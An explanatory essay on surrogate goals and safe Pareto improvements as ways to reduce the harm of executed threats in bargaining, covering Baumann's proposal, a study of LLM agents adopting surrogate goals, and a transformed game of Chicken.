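In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, someone who fears death threats decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The target may still pay and lose resources, but if they refuse and the extortionist carries out the threat, the extortionist makes a harmless sphere instead of killing anyone.

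In the calculation above, a surrogate goal reduces the damage from executed threats without changing how many there are. If it deflects a share f of them, the net value of the future becomes:

(1 − e) − k(1 − f)e

With a k of 100 and 1% of resources going to executed threats, deflecting 90% of them raises the net value from −0.01 to 0.89. Reducing k to 10 would raise it by the same amount.

The hard part is getting threateners to switch. They must believe that the target cares about the sphere, but a target who does care has a reason to hide it. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. The sphere must also be about as attractive to threaten as the original goal. Extortion becomes more common if the sphere is easier to threaten, but if it is harder, threateners may stick with the original goal or punish the target for changing.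 Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that usually neither side knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

A target's relatives also want the target to stay alive, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere affects only the target. An extortionist might therefore prefer the death threat unless the family adopts the same surrogate goal.

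In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone makes a threat, such as spending $100 on adverts attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. In another version of each, the person threatens to burn the same amount of money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

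Instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, and so did a method with three separate prompts. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the result under a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This last prompt doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, so it gives the model no reason to treat the threat less seriously.

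The study also included 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, to check that the models had not become overly concerned with saving banknotes. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions more reliably. But the study tested only how targets respond, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to threaten it, which the whole idea depends on.

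Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a negotiation that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would otherwise have negotiated. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. Each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

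In their version, one player also has an option that is always worse for that player than swerving. By using this option together with binding agreements and payments, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. The disaster at −9 becomes −2, while 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4 and 5 stays the same. The payoffs keep the same relative spacing, so each player has as much reason to dare as before and should play the same way, but a clash does much less damage.

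The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use such agreements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule them out by making other commitments too early. It also identifies a problem familiar from insurance, which is that someone who expects a failed negotiation to do little damage may demand more. The other side therefore has reason to agree only if it is confident that demands won't rise.
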